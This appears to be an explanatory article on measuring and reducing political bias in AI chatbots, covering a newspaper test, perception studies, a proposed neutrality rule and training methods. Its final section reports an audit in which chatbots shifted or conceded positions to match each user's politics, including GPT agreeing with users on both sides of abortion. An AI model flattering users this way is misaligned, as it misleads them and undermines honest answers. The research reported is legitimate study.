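| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% | 3% | 17% | 89% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% | – |
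| Arya (Gab) | 50% | 3% | 47% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% | 0% | 57% | 95% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% | 33% | 27% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% | 0% | 93% | 97% |

Gab, a right-wing social network, advertises its model Arya as having conservative principles, yet half of Arya's answers gave only the left's position. Gemini's answers were balanced because they presented both sides of nearly every question. Grok's were balanced overall mostly because it took the left's side on some questions and the right's on others. On transgender rights, for example, Grok gave only the right's position, which matches Elon Musk's public statements.

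The percentages are consistent with a set of 30 questions. If there were 30, Grok gave 12 left-only answers and 10 right-only ones, so reclassifying a single answer could have made its result nearly even. OpenAI's result, 24 left-only answers to one right-only, would still lean clearly left after such a change.

According to Mediaite, Google told the Post that Gemini is designed to give balanced responses, and Anthropic said that it trains Claude to treat political viewpoints equally and tests for bias before every launch. Neither company disputed the scoring in its statement. OpenAI, DeepSeek, Gab and xAI's parent company SpaceX did not respond.

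The Decoder objects that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or universal human rights, so presenting both sides would be misleading. This is fair on some questions. When the Post asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory, only Gemini offered an argument in favour, that expansion could strengthen the economy. Few people would consider the other models biased for leaving it out. But the objection doesn't explain GPT-5.5's support for single-payer healthcare and higher taxes on the wealthy, where people disagree mostly about values and costs. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek also argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have supported for decades.

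### What users perceive as slant

The Post based its test on a study by Andrew Hall and Justin Grimmer of Stanford and Sean Westwood of Dartmouth, who had members of the public judge the answers. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that 10,007 Americans made 180,126 evaluations. They compared anonymous answers that 24 models gave to questions on 30 political topics and judged which way each answer leaned.

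Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that on 18 of the 30 questions, people in both parties perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats in those of seven. People perceived four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's. On average, they rated Google's and DeepSeek's models as close to neutral and xAI's as the second most left-leaning.

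In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall reports a follow-up in which Americans considered Grok the most left-wing of the major models released by late summer 2025. If the researchers tested Grok without xAI's system prompt, this result is compatible with the rightward shift that The New York Times measured that summer.

DeepSeek's results also differ. It was almost neutral in the first study but 70% left-only in the Post's test. DeepSeek released new models in between, so the answers may have changed. The tests also measure different things. A mild answer that mentions only the left's argument may not seem slanted to a reader, but the Post's method would count it as left-only.

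When a model was told to be neutral, people rated its answers as less slanted and trusted them more. When one of Google's models was given this instruction and asked whether to abolish the death penalty, it presented strong arguments on both sides and concluded that there was no widespread consensus. Neutral answers also contained more words such as "complex" and "careful". A company that trained on such ratings might therefore teach its model to sound balanced without making its arguments fairer.

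Hall calls neutrality "not a panacea" and told Harrison that it could reinforce the status quo. A chatbot that always replies that opinion is divided gives users little reason to change existing law. Hall also thinks some facts and principles should outweigh the perception of slant.

### Why a model can pass one test and fail another

Anthropic tested whether a model responds equally well to requests for opposing views, while the Post tested what it argues when a user asks it to choose a policy. Claude could write equally good essays for and against single-payer healthcare and still argue only in favour when asked whether the country should adopt it. This difference between the tests would explain much of the gap between 95% and 57%, though they also used different versions of Claude.

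The word limit probably widened the gap. In 30 words, a model can make one argument properly or mention two briefly. Gemini included both sides 93% of the time, so the limit doesn't force a one-sided answer, but it may show which side a model puts first.

OpenAI's own test is harder to reconcile with the Post's result. It penalises answers that cover only one side of a disputed question, yet OpenAI found little bias on neutral prompts. The type of question may account for the difference, because OpenAI's neutral examples ask for an explanation, such as what role the border plays, rather than a decision about policy. GPT-5.5 is also newer than the models in OpenAI's published results and may lean further left. OpenAI could test these possibilities by using its own grader to score its models' answers to the Post's questions, with and without the word limit.

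Whether a model stays neutral also depends on how hard a tester pushes it. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that most had guardrails against taking sides, but users could easily get around them. Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4 were the exceptions.

### Maximum equal approval

In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) proposes that people on each side of a dispute judge whether an answer is neutral, rather than a company's grader or a reporter. Jonathan Stray is a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. His definition asks people whether the answer fairly includes their view among others, and they don't have to agree with it or prefer it. The best answer is the one with the highest approval that all sides reach together, which he calls maximum equal approval. The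 idea comes from Wikipedia, whose editors look for wording that opposed parties can accept as an accurate account of their views.

Suppose an answer about the death penalty wins approval from 80% of abolitionists and 40% of retentionists, and a second answer wins 60% of each. One way to apply Stray's rule is to score an answer by its lowest approval on any side:

score = min(approval on side A, approval on side B)

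The first answer scores 40% and the second 60%, so the second wins. Pooling the ratings could easily reverse the result. If abolitionists made up 70% of the raters, overall approval of the first answer would be 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 40% = 68%, compared with 60% for the second. Stray's rule prevents the larger group of raters from deciding what counts as fair.

Requiring exactly equal approval from both sides would sometimes be a mistake. An answer with 80% approval on one side and 70% on the other seems better than one with 60% on each, and the formula above selects the first. Stray's definition, read strictly, would reject it because the rates differ. Two survey results are seldom identical, so a developer would need to allow some difference anyway.

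Stray rejects two simpler definitions. A chatbot that never changed anyone's mind would have to hide good arguments or even lie when the facts favoured one side. Requiring objectivity isn't enough either, because a writer can mislead people with true statements by choosing which ones to include. So OpenAI, which aims for objectivity, still needs a rule for deciding which facts and views matter.

On the most bitter disputes, even the best answer may get little approval. Stray suggests, for example, that perhaps only 20% of each side would accept any answer as fair when the question is whether the war in Gaza is a genocide. Psychologists have repeatedly found that partisans see balanced news reports as hostile to their own side.

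### Where equal approval fails

The rule can reward a false answer when one side is wrong about the facts. Suppose people ask whether widespread fraud decided the 2020 US election. Answer A says no and gives the evidence. Answer B treats the matter as unresolved. Answer C describes the fraud claims in detail and explains why investigators rejected them. Imagine these approval rates:

| Answer | People who reject the fraud claims | People who believe them | Lowest approval |
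|---|---|---|---|
| A: no, with evidence | 90% | 20% | 20% |
| B: the matter is unresolved | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| C: explains the claims and why they failed | 75% | 40% | 40% |

Answer B wins under Stray's rule, although it misleads people. Stray expects accurate answers to do well, since a side that cares about evidence will object when an answer leaves that evidence out. But this doesn't help when a side rejects the evidence. A developer also can't exclude the believers as a fringe group, because Stray judges a position's significance by how many people hold it or how many it affects. A developer could instead discard inaccurate answers first and apply the rule to the rest. Answer C would then win, which seems right, but somebody would have to decide which answers are accurate.

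Another problem arises when a minority's freedom is at stake, because the result can depend on which groups the developer counts as sides. Suppose both main parties want to ban a small religious group from preaching in public and disagree only about the penalty. An answer that compares fines with prison sentences might win approval from 75% of each party but only 10% of the group's members. An answer that also gives the case against any ban might win approval from 55% of each of the three groups. If the developer compares each answer's lowest approval from any side and counts only the two parties, the first answer wins by 75% to 55%. If it also counts the religious group, the second wins by 55% to 10%.

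Once a small group counts as a side, Stray's rule gives it the same weight as a large one, so the rule is much better for minorities than pooled ratings. But including the group only ensures that users read its argument, because describing the ban fairly from all three perspectives is not the same as recommending against it.

### A different political centre

The companies' tests rely on American politics. OpenAI took its topics from US party platforms and prominent cultural issues, though it reports early signs that the same kinds of bias appear in other regions. Anthropic says it focused on US debates and did not assess how Claude performs elsewhere. An answer favouring single-payer healthcare counts as left-leaning in the Post's test, but it would reveal less about a model's politics in Sweden, where taxes already pay for most healthcare.

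*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in Swedish before Sweden's September 2026 election. It combined 107 policy proposals from popular online voting guides with 77 writing tasks, such as essays and blog posts, each in neutral, positive and negative versions, for a total of 24,717 prompts per model.

Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral had similar profiles, while Grok differed most on subjects such as migration, crime and gender. ChatGPT wrote neutral or ambivalent text more often than the others, although OpenAI's model had been the most one-sided in the Post's test. The two tests differed in language and subjects, but the difference in task may matter more. An essay on a proposal gives a model much more room for discussion than a 30-word answer to a direct question.

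The Social Democrats, who lead the left bloc, were the closest party to all six models, but after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, no model was significantly closer to one party than to another. They conclude that no model clearly prefers a party, and that the results depend on the issue and the task. A Danish team was more critical after asking several leading models to take positions on statements from candidate questionnaires. University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports the team's conclusion that chatbots are biased and that people should not use them for political advice. Asking a model for a position is closer to the Post's method than to asking it for an essay, so the contrast between the two Scandinavian studies fits the American pattern.

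Equal approval is harder to apply in Sweden, which has eight parties in parliament. If each party counts as a side, the least satisfied party determines an answer's score. If a developer instead grouped the parties into the usual left and right blocs, an answer could satisfy most of the right bloc while treating its smallest party unfairly.

### Training for equal treatment

In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) try to remove a kind of bias that a count of left and right arguments would miss. They asked GPT-5.5 to criticise Christianity and then Islam. It listed many harms by Christianity, but declined to make a blanket attack on Islam and distinguished the religion from the practices of some societies and movements. Either answer might seem reasonable alone, so a reader can see the unequal treatment only by comparing them.

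The researchers score sentiment consistency, which is whether a model uses similar rhetoric for paired subjects, such as socialism and capitalism or Obama and Reagan. They also score helpfulness consistency, which is whether the model engages properly with requests about those subjects. A model could score high on sentiment consistency by hedging everything, or on helpfulness consistency by enthusiastically arguing whatever the user wants.

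In training, another model scores each answer on contested topics for balance and for helpfulness. The reward is the product of the two:

reward = balance × helpfulness

A perfectly balanced refusal earns nothing, because its helpfulness is zero. If the researchers had added the scores instead, the refusal would still have earned points for balance. A separate set of prompts rewards helpfulness alone. The researchers trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B on roughly 500 prompts of each kind, with these results:

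| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93% of its answers in the Post's test but scored only 40.5% here, so mentioning both sides doesn't guarantee equal treatment. Grok 4.3 had the most even split between left-only and right-only answers in the Post's test but the lowest rhetoric score among the commercial models in the table.

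Qwen improved a lot, but its training and testing used the same list of manipulative techniques, which gave it an advantage over models that had never trained on the list. Phan and colleagues reduced this problem by using Gemini as the judge in training and GPT-5.5 in testing, and they report that the ranking of models stays the same with other judges. Training also made Qwen value the lives of people from different racial groups more equally, although it was not directly trained to do so. One of the researchers is Dan Hendrycks, the xAI adviser who once suggested that models should lean slightly towards Trump.

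The helpfulness measure can miss unequal treatment because it averages the scores of individual answers. A model that helped the left fully and the right halfway would score the same as one that helped both three-quarters of the way. The sentiment measure compares the answers directly, but only for differences in rhetoric.

The training also treats the centre as the midpoint between two examples that a model writes for each topic, one left-leaning and one right-leaning. Answers at that midpoint earn the highest reward for balance. If the left example were moderate and the right one extreme, the midpoint would be on the right. The method also favours open criticism over protection from it. A model could treat Islam and Christianity equally by declining to criticise either, but the reward for helpfulness pushes it to criticise both. This gives users more freedom to criticise religion, but some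 believers would probably consider it less neutral than refusing to criticise either.

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) address biased training data instead. They trained a small Llama model on articles that Claude had written from four political perspectives, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. Each prompt carried a label naming the perspective. They then tested the model with a label it had not seen in training, "UNBIASED". They hoped the model would learn to connect the slant with the label and leave the slant out when the label changed.

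On Anthropic's paired prompts, the model trained on labelled articles scored 64.8% for even-handedness, compared with 49.8% for a model trained on the same articles without labels. A model trained with random labels scored 49.4%, so the extra text alone didn't help. The original Llama model, which had never trained on the biased articles, scored 82.0%. Training on the unlabelled articles therefore lowered the score by 32.2 points, and the labels prevented just under half of that drop. The labelled model also refused less often than the original (0.5% compared with 8.7%), which a user might prefer.

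Harris and colleagues treat these figures as indicating only the direction of the effect, partly because Claude models both wrote the articles and graded the results. The method might help a developer who knows which way its data leans but can't replace it. It also makes political control easier. Because the model's answers followed the labels, an operator who can select "UNBIASED" could just as easily select a partisan perspective.

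### Answers that change with the user

Most of these tests send each prompt in a new conversation, so the model has no information about the person asking except what is in the prompt. In Timoneda's September 2026 audit, scripted users first revealed their politics and later pressed twice for a direct answer. Every system adapted its view on pineapple pizza to the user, which shows that they could do the same on politics. Any restraint on abortion therefore came from how their developers built them.

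Claude took a position on abortion with 35% of strongly conservative users and almost nobody else, though its position did not move towards theirs. Under Anthropic's traits, Claude should not take sides on abortion with anyone, so this is unequal treatment even if each answer is polite and accurate. As with GPT, an average across all users would hide most of this difference. If one user in five were strongly conservative, Claude would take a position in only about 7% of conversations and would look almost uniformly neutral.

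Five of the six systems kept the same position on climate change and Nazism for every user, while Grok made the most concessions to people who doubted climate change. So most developers seem to have separated settled questions from contested ones, at least in these clear cases.

The audit also shows a weakness in any test that relies on users' approval. Because GPT agreed with each user about abortion, both sides might say its answers represented their view fairly without having read the other side's case. To apply Stray's rule properly, researchers would have to collect the answers given to users of each political identity and have people from every side judge all of them.
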